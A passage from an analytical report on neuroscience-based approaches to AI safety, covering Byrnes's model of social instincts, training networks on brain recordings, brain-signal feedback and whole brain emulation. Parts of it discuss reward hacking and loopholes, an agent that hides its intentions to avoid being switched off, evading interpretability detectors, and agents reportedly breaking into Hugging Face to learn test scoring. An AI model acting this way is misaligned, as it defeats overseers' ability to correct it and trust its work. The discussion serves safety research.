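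Many scientists would reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists believe it contains specialised modules that evolution built, and some NeuroAI researchers compare it to a network that evolution has trained. If either group is right, part of what makes people compassionate may lie in the innate structure of the cortex, and a designer would have to copy much more than a few drives.

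### How a thought triggers a drive

The genes that build the steering system can't specify anything a person will learn, such as "my friend Zoe has lost her job". The cortex represents this fact as an unlabelled pattern of activity, which differs from one person to the next. Yet the thought can make someone feel awful within a second. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how such patterns get their meaning. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and introduces it with the example of the fear of spiders.

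Part of the brainstem receives signals from the eyes and responds to small things that skitter. This detector is crude. A centipede may set it off, while a motionless spider may not. When it fires, the heart speeds up, and the eyes and attention turn to the spider. Meanwhile, a small group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives the current activity of the cortex and predicts how strongly the body will react. The brain then calculates

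error = actual reaction − predicted reaction

and adjusts the connections of these neurons to make the error smaller next time. This is how engineers train a network on labelled examples, except that here an innate reflex supplies the labels. After a few spiders, the predictor also responds to cobwebs, to a certain corner of the basement and to the word "spider". The steering system treats a strong prediction much as it treats the detector itself, so a person who hears that there is a spider behind her is frightened before she sees it.

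If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, the predictor could wrongly learn to associate the singer with alarm. Byrnes suggests that it avoids this mistake because the reflex first forces the daydream out of the cortex, and the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what she sees.

Reading another person's feelings takes one more step. Other innate detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking by switching on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another human". For a fraction of a second, this signal disconnects the cortex's representation of feelings from the person's own body. Any stress the cortex represents at that moment probably belongs to whoever she is thinking about. The predictors have already learned from her own experience which patterns go with stress or pleasure, so they can now send the steering system an estimate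 of how Zoe feels.

Finally, the steering system turns this into a reward. Byrnes describes the calculation in words and diagrams, and the simplest formula that fits them is

reward = *a* × *f* × *p*

Here *p* is the other person's apparent pleasure, which is negative if she is in distress. *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is the observer's own arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her. A friend's distress therefore gives a negative reward, which Byrnes identifies with compassion, while an enemy's distress gives a positive one.

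The same circuit could also explain why people want others to like them. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person she is looking at. Her pleasure at that moment is often pleasure about that person. *Social drives 1* (2025), a later post by Byrnes, therefore divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
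|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: wanting friends to be happy | Approval: wanting friends to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

Byrnes is confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the reading of feelings, and much less sure about the circuit for compassion and spite. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the third preprint version of his 2024 post, is still subtitled "a sketch". Nobody has found the neurons that represent friend and enemy. He cites an experiment in which rats freed other rats from restraints only if they were on friendly terms, but he acknowledges that the rats may simply have an innate liking for the sounds of a happy rat.

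The theory is also hard to test. One reader of *Social drives 1* proposed several psychological experiments, such as recording people's facial muscles while prompts made them alternately admire and condemn the same person. Byrnes responded that he could easily explain either result. If so, neither result would be evidence for the theory, and the same may be true of many such experiments. He would rather trace the neurons, for example by finding the brainstem's face detector and following its connections.

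### The argument for studying social instincts

Byrnes's case for this research rests on a condition and can be set out in four steps:

1. If AGI is brain-like, it will learn from rewards, so its programmers will have to choose a reward function.
2. Most of the reward functions they might choose would make it indifferent to human welfare.
3. Human social instincts are the only known source of compassion in a mind of this kind.
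4. Researchers should therefore find out how these instincts work.

The first premise is true almost by definition. Byrnes supports the second with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people or programs try to maximise it. A programmer who asks an AI for a file without memory leaks doesn't want it to delete all the code, although this would satisfy the request. Byrnes argues that nobody can train a program to find clever solutions without also training it to find clever loopholes, because both satisfy the specification in a way the programmer didn't foresee.

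Programmers already deal with loopholes by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well for years and then fail suddenly. An agent that plans well enough will plan around a programmer who might switch it off, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It may hide its intentions until nobody can stop it. This danger comes from wanting particular outcomes in the distant future, and Byrnes doesn't think it is inevitable. People care about outcomes but also about things like keeping promises, and he believes a brain-like AGI could have a similar mixture of motives, though nobody yet knows how to produce it.

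The third premise is the reason to study the brain, but Byrnes hasn't shown that neuroscience is necessary for safety. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another part of the series, describes reverse-engineering human social instincts as one path to safety. Byrnes also recommends a purely computational research programme, which he calls reward function design, and gives it four stars out of five for priority. It would build on methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. If this research produced a good reward function on its own, nobody would need to study the hypothalamus to design one. Byrnes thinks each line of research would help the other, so on his account neuroscience is useful for safety and perhaps the quickest route.

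One could also let an AGI learn on its own and then inspect its motives. Byrnes supports interpretability research but doubts that it would be enough for a brain-like AGI. Such an AGI would have millions of concepts, and inspectors might need a long time to understand just one. Because it would keep learning, they would also have to keep pausing it to inspect it again. A careless competitor that never paused its AGI would get ahead.

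### A robot that is moved by distress

Suppose a designer wants a household robot to care when the old man it looks after is unhappy. A crude reward function might subtract one point for every second that the robot's camera shows a crying face. Comforting the man takes ten minutes, so the robot would lose 600 points, but it would lose only five if it spent five seconds leaving the room. A good learning algorithm will therefore learn to leave.

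People do this too, and Byrnes remarks that he finds it easy to explain why they look away from suffering and harder to explain why they sometimes don't. But leaving the room works less well for a person than for this robot, because in his model the brain's rewards depend on what she believes as well as what she sees. After leaving, she still knows that her friend is crying, and her predictors can keep sending the signal.

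The designer could therefore base the penalty on the robot's belief that the man is unhappy. She would need a predictor that recognises this belief among the robot's millions of learned patterns. The brain trains its predictors on the person's own feelings, but a robot that has never been miserable has nothing comparable to learn from. She would have to give the robot internal states that resemble human distress, or train the predictor on examples that people have labelled.

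The robot can still escape the penalty without helping. *Social drives 1* lists several ways people switch off their sympathy, and a robot with the same circuit could use all of them. It could think about something else, see the man as an enemy or a kind of machine, or decide that he is unimportant or really fine. It could also make him happy in a way he would hate, such as by secretly drugging his tea. The man could get whatever he wanted by pretending to cry. And if the detector is triggered too easily, the robot may try to console objects such as teddy bears.

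In people, according to Byrnes, other drives limit these failures. Anxiety brings their attention back to a suffering friend. The desire for approval makes them enjoy being helpful, and usually outweighs any temptation to drug unhappy people against their will. A designer who copied sympathy alone would therefore get something more dangerous than ordinary human kindness. She has to specify whose distress counts and how much, how the robot recognises it, what keeps the robot concerned when concern is inconvenient, and what makes it put the man's wishes ahead of his mood.

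In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes discusses a further problem with basing rewards on an agent's thoughts. He quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that training against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that the detector misses. Byrnes agrees that the method deserves its bad reputation but defends it under certain conditions. His model of the brain suggests one form of protection. In his model, the cortex learns its concepts from prediction errors rather than rewards, so rewards don't directly teach it to disguise them. The protection is incomplete, since people can still see suffering strangers as less than human.

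### Why building might be easier than understanding

Neuroscientists often say that understanding the brain will take centuries. Byrnes agrees but still expects brain-like AGI much sooner. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), he explains why with the example of a group of about thirty neurons in lobsters and crabs that produces the rhythm driving part of the stomach. Scientists have mapped the group's connections and studied it for decades but still can't fully explain how it works, while a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code.

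Evolution can produce untidy mechanisms, and Byrnes compares the brain to a circuit of 37 logic gates that the researcher Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in the 1990s. The circuit worked partly through stray electrical effects that no engineer would have planned, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. But Byrnes argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and write their own program to do the same. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to discover than those of a worm with a hundred neurons, because researchers know which human abilities they want to explain. Any detail of the worm, by contrast, might be an accident or might help it survive an event that happens once in five generations.

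The lobster example makes this look easier than it is. Programmers can replace the lobster's neurons because they already know another way to produce a rhythm. For decades, they couldn't program common sense even though they knew what it does. Byrnes calls his belief that people already vaguely understand the cortex a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". Still, his distinction is sound, because someone building a learning algorithm doesn't have to explain everything a brain has learned with it or every molecule it runs on.

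The worry for safety is that, if Byrnes is right, people will learn how to build a brain-like AGI before they learn how to make it care about them. He is most confident about the cortex, which he thinks applies one fairly uniform learning method everywhere. He is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem, where an instinct may have survived because it helped in 500 situations and did harm in only 499, with no simple rule behind it. In a comment below the post, he wrote that AGI doesn't require understanding human social instincts, but that understanding them would be "awfully helpful" for aligning it and will be harder than understanding the cortex.

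Neuroscience could then improve safety or reduce it, depending on what neuroscientists study. Studying how the cortex learns, as Flourish intends to, would bring brain-like AGI closer. Studying the hypothalamus would mostly help researchers design that AGI's motives. Byrnes would like to see more research on the hypothalamus soon.

His later work is in some tension with this pessimism about instincts. In the 2020 post, Byrnes suggested that an instinct may have no tidy explanation, but in his 2024 sketch he derives compassion, spite and much of the desire for status from one neat circuit. He calls this elegant and says nobody had reason to expect it. Social instincts may be simpler than he feared, or the real circuits may be as untidy as the lobster's and the sketch may describe only the part simple enough to diagram.

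### Language models as a counterexample

Today's chatbots can comfort people and usually follow instructions in a sensible way, even though they contain no copy of the hypothalamus. They learned this from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers. This seems to refute the third premise, because human text is another source of considerate behaviour.

Byrnes replies that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation. A model that has learned to predict what a helpful person would write can write it. Nothing in biology works this way, he says. A child imitates when her own drives make imitation attractive. She may want pink sunglasses if a popular classmate wears them, but not if a classmate she despises does. A brain-like AGI would also choose what to imitate, based on what its reward function made attractive.

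He adds that imitation limits what a model can do. In January 2026 he wrote that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of being able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He argues that human societies invented language and science from nothing, and that language models could not. Since then, frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 and in research mathematics have made it harder to argue that they can't work out anything new.

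Those scores aren't conclusive, because developers now also train their models heavily with reinforcement learning. The more a model's abilities come from rewards, the less Byrnes's reassuring explanation of why chatbots behave well applies to it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test would be scored, behaved much as one would expect from his second premise. His argument is therefore weakest if developers reach AGI mainly by imitation, and it becomes more relevant to language models as they rely more on rewards. Even then, it would show only that the choice of reward matters, and developers could still look for a good one without studying the brain.

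### Human flaws and inhuman powers

The roadmap's warning that people are a poor model of safety applies especially to this proposal, because Byrnes's theory traces cruelty and compassion to the same circuit. He agrees that copying human instincts wholesale would be a terrible idea, and he doesn't want an AGI with bloodlust or a craving for status. He wants to understand the instincts so that designers can choose among them. In the formula above, a programmer could remove spite by never letting *f* fall below zero, a limit for which humans faced no selection pressure.

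Favouritism is harder to remove. Sympathy makes people help the person in front of them at the expense of others, as the psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy*. Byrnes accepts most of Bloom's practical advice, such as being more impartial and weighing costs and benefits. But he thinks the impartial concern Bloom recommends comes from sympathy and the desire for approval, so a mind without these drives would have no reason to care about people impartially.

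A copied drive might also work differently in a more powerful mind. The factor *a* in the formula depends on how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes mentions that his nine-year-old longs to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. An AGI that had nothing to fear or gain from people might regard everyone the way the boy regarded the younger child, and its compassion would fade as its power grew. A designer could hold *a* constant, but evolution never tested such a drive. Software might also be able to rewrite its own reward function, whereas people can't edit their hypothalamus to stop feeling guilt.

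Byrnes thinks a careful upbringing would not solve this. Programmers can choose the environment in which a brain-like AGI grows up, but it will keep learning after it leaves. He compares it to a child who moves to a distant city and gradually drops the habits her parents taught her. In the long run, he expects the AGI's character to depend on its reward function and the real world, and programmers control only the reward function.

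Byrnes doesn't yet have a reward function to recommend. He has also said it would count against this route if human social instincts turned out to depend inextricably on having a human body and growing up among people, or if nobody could build in sympathy without jealousy and self-interest. Neuroscientists may be able to find out whether either is true, but his account of the hypothalamus gives little reason to expect an answer before somebody builds AGI.

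## Training AI on recordings of brain activity

Byrnes wants researchers to work out how a brain circuit functions and then write a program that does the same. Another approach is to record a brain while it does something well and train an artificial network to reproduce the recorded activity, hoping that the network will pick up whatever makes the brain good at it. This approach needs data from neuroscience but no explanation of the data, so if it made AI safer, researchers could use it before they had a theory of the brain.

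### The second loss

The usual method adds a second loss to the one that trains the network for its task:

L = L_task + λ·L_brain

L_task is the network's error on the task, such as labelling photographs. L_brain measures how much the network's internal activity differs from the activity neuroscientists recorded when an animal or a person saw the same photographs. The number λ, which the researchers usually choose, sets how much a mismatch with the brain counts compared with an error on the task. If λ is zero, the network is trained in the ordinary way. A larger λ makes the network's activity more like the brain's, but with a very large λ the network would imitate the visual cortex well and label photographs badly.

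A network and a cortex have different numbers of units, so researchers can't compare them one to one. Some add an extra layer that predicts each recorded neuron's response from the network's activity, and use the prediction error as L_brain. Others compare similarities. If a mouse's neurons respond almost identically to a fox and a dog, the network's units should too. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, calculated how similar the responses to each pair of images were, on a scale from −1 to 1, and defined

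L_brain = Σ [arctanh(s_network) − arctanh(s_brain)]²

where the sum runs over pairs of images. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 counts for much more than the difference between 0.10 and 0.15. Li and colleagues argue that matching similarities is stricter than predicting neurons, because an extra layer can hide differences by rescaling and recombining the network's activity.

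### Adversarial examples

Most of these experiments aim to make AI systems more robust, particularly to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the system get it wrong, such as the photograph of a chihuahua that a classifier labelled a microwave.

Training shifts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can leave the weights alone, calculate how the loss depends on each pixel, and shift the pixels to increase it. For a picture *x*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves

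maximise L_task(*x* + *δ*), with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

Here *ε* is the strength of the attack, the most that any pixel may change. If black is 0 and white is 1, an ordinary digital image has 255 steps between them, so an attack with *ε* = 1/255 changes each pixel by at most one step, which people can't see.

The attack works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit sums 10,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If the attacker moves every pixel by 0.004 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only about 0.04.

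Mineault and colleagues attribute the weakness to the patterns that networks learn. Many patterns in a photograph help to predict its label, but most are fragile, and a network trained only to get the labels right will use these as readily as the sturdy ones. Attackers have also fooled language models and KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. People rarely fall for such tricks, so the brain is an obvious place to look for a defence.

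### Mouse and monkey experiments

Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1, the first area of the cortex to process images. A neuron's response to the same photograph varies from one showing to the next, so they trained a separate network to predict the responses and used its predictions as the target. They then trained image classifiers at several values of λ. A value of 2 made almost no difference, but higher values made the classifiers steadily better at recognising noisy pictures. At 20, the value used in the main experiments, the classifiers lost only a little accuracy on clean pictures. When the team used the raw recordings as the target instead, they didn't see the same improvement.

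The researchers also measured the smallest change to the pixels that would fool each classifier. The median was 0.0025 for an ordinary classifier, 0.0034 for the one trained on mouse data, and 0.0030 for a control trained on a shuffled version of the mouse data, which no longer contained any information about which photographs look alike to a mouse. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on that information.

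*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 image-recognition networks and found that those whose activity better predicted the responses of neurons in monkey V1 also tended to withstand weak adversarial attacks better (a correlation of 0.85). It then replaced the first stage of several networks with a fixed model of V1, rather than adding a second loss. The model, built from published measurements, has filters for stripes of various widths and angles, units modelled on the two kinds of cell that Hubel and Wiesel found, and random noise like that of real neurons. Training adjusts only the later layers. Much of the resulting protection came from the noise, although noise without the V1 filters worked less well.

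Other groups went back to matching recordings. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that represents whole objects. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani, Nix and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to label photographs and predict V1 responses at the same time, and learned the balance between the two losses during training. Shuffling the recordings removed the benefit completely, which is better evidence that the brain data mattered than Li and colleagues had. But the paper tested distortions such as blur, which are easier to resist than deliberate attacks.

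The results for the monkey experiments in the table come mainly from a comparison by Mineault and colleagues.

| Experiment | Brain data | Test | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 | Random noise at the strongest level | About 50%, up from about 20% |
| Dapello and colleagues, V1 | Published measurements of monkey V1 | Several adversarial attacks, including *ε* = 1/255 | 37 points higher for one widely used network, 18 for an older one |
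| Dapello and colleagues, IT | 188 neurons in monkey IT | Adversarial attacks with *ε* = 0.001 on familiar kinds of picture and 0.002 on unfamiliar ones | 21 and 11 points higher |
| Safarani and colleagues | 458 neurons in monkey V1 | 14 kinds of distortion, without deliberate attacks | 9% higher on average, with gains on 9 of the 14 |

These gains look large partly because the attacks were weak. An *ε* of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step in brightness. The table also compares brain-trained networks with undefended ones, but a developer who cares about safety would want to know whether brain data beat the best alternative.

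### The competition from adversarial training

The best alternative is adversarial training, which needs no brain data. During training, the computer repeatedly alters pictures to fool the network and adds them to the training set with their correct labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is far more effective than their own method against the kind of attack used in training. The smallest change that fools an adversarially trained network is about 0.029, more than eight times as large as for their network.

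Adversarial training, however, is slow, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and may do little against disturbances that were not part of the training. Dapello and colleagues found that it worked best against adversarial attacks, but that their V1 model was 3.3 points ahead of the best rival when they averaged over attacks and everyday distortions.

Adversarial training hasn't solved the problem either. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust classifiers of small photographs took as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and still did worse than people. For larger photographs, they cite a prediction that reaching human robustness this way would take orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4. In their roadmap, they therefore consider whether brain data could offer a better method.

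It first estimates how much recording would be needed for a "digital twin", a network that predicts how neurons respond to any picture. To capture 80% of the predictable variation in the responses, researchers would need to record for about 3 hours in monkey V1, 8 hours in mouse V1, and 26 hours in V4, a later area of the monkey's visual system. A single session with electrodes lasts 3 or 4 hours at most. Pooling data from many animals reduces the recording needed from each new one. In one study, a network already trained on eight mice needed 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to match a network trained only on 76 minutes from that mouse.

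These hours are enough for predicting neurons' responses to ordinary pictures, but they don't guarantee that a network trained on the recordings will gain the brain's robustness. Mineault and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They used a robust artificial network, the "teacher", in place of the brain because it could provide unlimited, noise-free data. They then trained "student" networks on a simple recognition task and attacked them. With the smallest training set, an ordinary student got 45% right, one that also matched the teacher's activity got 62%, and one with adversarial training got 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one point. In a similar simulation with small photographs, the benefit of matching the teacher shrank and then disappeared as they added noise to the teacher's activity.

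That is discouraging, since real recordings are noisier and scarcer than the simulated ones. Even so, the roadmap estimates that gaining one more point through adversarial training alone could take twice as much computing power, so the extra point might be worthwhile. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from brain data to robust AI is "rather narrow". They recommend recording how brains respond to adversarial pictures, because the experiments so far have used only clean ones.

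### Replacing the mouse

A later experiment makes it unclear what the mouse recordings contributed. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the similarities in Li and colleagues' target had a correlation of 0.83 with pixel-by-pixel similarities between the photographs. So they kept the second loss but computed its target from pixel similarities instead of mouse recordings. In most of their experiments, the target is 1 if the pixel similarity of two photographs is above 0.8, −1 if it is below −0.8, and 0 otherwise.

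This gave the same protection as the mouse data against random noise and two kinds of attack and, like the mouse data, failed against a third. The mouse experiment was still useful, because it led to the loss that Attias and colleagues simplified. But a developer who wants this protection today can get it from a few lines of code, without a laboratory.

V1 is so close to the eye that its activity still resembles the image, but a simple rule is unlikely to reproduce the activity of a late area like IT. It's also unclear whether IT explains human robustness. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) suggests that artificial neurons can match the robustness of the corresponding neurons in monkeys. If so, people may resist adversarial examples because of how the brain combines signals from many neurons, which copying individual neurons would miss.

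Making a network robust doesn't necessarily make it more brain-like, either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested nine adversarially trained networks and found that they were no more similar to monkey V4 and IT than ordinary networks were. But in V1, Dapello and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks predicted neurons better than any others. Robustness may go with similarity to the brain in the early stages of vision but not in later ones. If so, making a network more brain-like would be an unreliable way to make it robust.

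### Brain-tuning speech models

For language, researchers need recordings from people, and most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen and typically takes an image of the brain every second or two. Each point in the image averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons.

Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, took two models already trained on 960 hours of recorded speech and trained them further, solely to predict the fMRI responses of people listening to podcast stories. The training data came from three people who each listened to about 16 hours of stories. They tested the models on data from another five people.

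Tuning made the models up to 50% better at predicting brain activity, and the tuned models matched the original ones with only about a fifth as much data from a new person. The improvement carried over to 16 people in a different study who had heard a different story. These results are valuable to neuroscientists, who can now study each person with less time in a scanner.

The benefit to AI was smaller. Moussa and Toneva tested the models on recognising speech sounds and types of sentence. The tuned models never did worse than the originals, and they improved with more brain data. With enough data, they matched a model tuned on the internal activity of Llama 2, an ordinary language model. As with the mice, a substitute that needs no brain recordings gave a similar benefit.

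### Training a model to lose its match with the brain

Language models predict brain activity fairly well even without being trained to. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested whether the models need this resemblance to the brain. They trained models to keep predicting text but discard whatever in their internal activity helped predict fMRI responses. This amounts to making λ negative in the formula above.

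Merlin and Toneva used three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama) and two sets of brain recordings. In one, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter book one word at a time. In the other, six people read podcast stories. For comparison, the researchers put other models through the same procedure with the brain images in the wrong order, so these models kept their resemblance to the brain. They compared only pairs of models that predicted text equally well but differed clearly in how well they predicted brain activity. With BERT and the Harry Potter data, the models for six of the eight readers met this condition.

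Merlin and Toneva then ran more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. Overall, the models that had lost their resemblance to the brain did significantly worse. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama, just short of significant for GPT-2 with the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055), and inconsistent for GPT-2 with the podcast stories. Averaged over all the models, the difference was not significant in any single area of language.

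The size of the effect is hard to judge because the main measure is a win rate. A model wins a test if it does significantly better than the model it is compared with, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to resemble the brain more. These models did better than the comparison models in every setting, but not always better than the original models.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that resemblance to the brain is necessary for competence in language, but their result can be read more simply. The information that helps to predict a reader's brain activity presumably includes what the words mean and how they fit together, so removing it would damage any system that works with language. The original models had acquired their resemblance to the brain from text alone, so the experiment gives developers no reason to think that they need brain recordings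 to build a competent model.

It is also weak evidence about safety. A model that understands sentences better may misread fewer instructions, which helps with specification, but it could also use that understanding to deceive people. None of the tests measured whether a model tells the truth, refuses to help with a crime or stays within the limits of its task. There is little reason to expect a model to learn these qualities from the recordings, because the language areas of an honest reader and a dishonest one probably respond to Harry Potter in much the same way. To teach an AI what people value, researchers would have to record brain activity that depends on those values.

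### Brain signals in place of ratings

Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology and co-founder of Zander Labs, proposes training AI on recordings of brain activity. He coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for a device that reads a person's mental state from outside the skull without any effort on her part. It needs no surgery, unlike the implants some companies are developing. In an interview for Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here's how*, he calls his work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem".

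Developers now ask people to rate a model's answers, train a second network to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. Zander would replace the ratings with continuous feedback from the brain. Rating an answer takes effort and yields one judgement about the whole, whereas a brain signal could show which sentence confused or annoyed the reader. It might also reveal reactions that she would be too polite to report or didn't notice.

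How much brain activity reveals depends on how it is recorded. The usual portable method is electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined electrical activity of huge numbers of neurons. With EEG, researchers can often tell whether someone is alert or drowsy and whether she is working hard. They can also detect a characteristic response within about half a second of her noticing an error. But a single response is faint, easily lost among signals from blinks and muscles, and doesn't show what seemed wrong. A reader might produce the same signal in response to a false claim, a spelling mistake or an unwelcome truth.

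Better sensors and software may reduce this problem, but they can't correct the rater's judgement. Suppose an AI writes a program with a hidden security flaw and the rater doesn't notice it. She gives the program a good rating, and her brain produces no error signal because that signal depends on noticing the error. Training on a perfect reading of her approval would still reward the AI for writing the flawed program.

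Imperfect readings of brain activity add to the rater's own errors. If a rater judges 90% of answers correctly and the device reads her judgement correctly 80% of the time, the signal is right about 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Developers can average out random misreadings by collecting more data, which continuous feedback would provide, but this doesn't remove mistakes that most raters make. Those shared mistakes matter more as the capability gap grows, because a more capable AI will more often produce work whose flaws nobody notices.

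A brain signal may sometimes be a worse guide than the rating it replaces. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer at first, then reflect and mark it down. Training an AI on her first reaction would reward the flattery. Existential Hope's summary of the interview mentions the risk that social networks will exploit people's unconscious reactions to manipulate them. An AI that learns from such reactions could do the same, even if its developers mean well. By Goodhart's law, it would learn to produce the signal of approval, which it could do without pleasing people.

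Feedback of this kind could still be useful. A self-driving car could slow down when its passenger is frightened, and a tutoring program could try another explanation when a pupil is lost. In both cases the designer cares about the person's own state, which the person can't be mistaken about in the way that a rater can be mistaken about a program. But alignment also covers things that people don't see or understand. A fair test of Zander's claim would be to train one model on people's ratings and another on the same people's brain signals, then count how often each model produces work with flaws that those people missed.

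## Whole brain emulation

Brain recordings like those in the last section capture a small part of what a brain does. A whole brain emulation would be a computer program that reproduces one person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Supporters hope that such a program would be both safe AGI and human augmentation. It would have human values, so nobody would have to design a reward function for it. Byrnes wrote in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that with an emulation "we kinda know what we're getting". People could also copy the emulation and, with enough computing power, run it faster than a biological brain.

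Whole brain emulation requires more neuroscience than any other route to safe AGI. It needs a map of the brain's wiring, knowledge of how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, and rules for how the connections change with experience. In principle, it doesn't require a theory of intelligence, just as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it had no memory of it. This matters for safety because people would rely on the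 program in situations that no diary covers.

### From tissue to program

Emulating a brain takes five steps:

1. **Scan the tissue.** Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope.
2. **Trace the connectome.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, the contacts through which it signals to other neurons. People then correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading.
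3. **Infer each neuron's behaviour from its structure.** Researchers estimate how strongly each synapse acts, what makes the neuron fire, and how both change over time.
4. **Simulate.** A computer calculates the activity of all the neurons together, moment by moment.
5. **Validate.** Researchers compare the result with recordings from living animals, including animals in which they have silenced certain neurons, and connect the program to a simulated body to see whether it behaves correctly.

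Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers must make any recordings of that brain's activity beforehand.

Tracing neurons has become much cheaper and faster. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first connectome, of a worm with about 300 neurons, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. In 2018, tracing one fruit fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work. By 2021, better software had cut this to 19 minutes.

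In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published the complete connectome of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses to the neurons that control movement. They can also compare it with a complete map from a female to see how wiring differs between the sexes and between individuals. AI did most of the tracing, but experts still spent years checking the map.

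The table compares progress in mapping with progress in recording. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned; proofreading under way | About 80%, roughly once a second |
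| Fruit fly | About 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete in both sexes | Single cells in roughly the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients |

The MICrONS project's cubic millimetre of mouse brain contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. In the human sample, people have fully proofread only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

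Mapping brains will probably stay ahead of recording their activity. Preserved tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary, whereas recording requires keeping the brain alive, and light scatters before it reaches the deeper parts. The usual method of recording many neurons at once tracks calcium inside the cells, and in zebrafish it is about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons.

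### The missing step

The third step is the hardest because there is too little data about how neurons behave. Computing power is a smaller problem, at least for now. Researchers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without a human connectome.

An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet and how large the contact is, but very little about the molecules there, which help determine how strongly one neuron affects the other. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, add that chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit works without visibly altering its structure. They also warn that scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for about forty years and still can't fully explain how its genes, development and wiring produce its behaviour.

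Researchers can fill the gap in several ways. In a study of mouse cortex that Zanichelli and colleagues call a landmark, the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength, so scans can be used to estimate at least that property. Expansion microscopy can reveal other properties. It swells the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and coloured labels then show which molecules are present.

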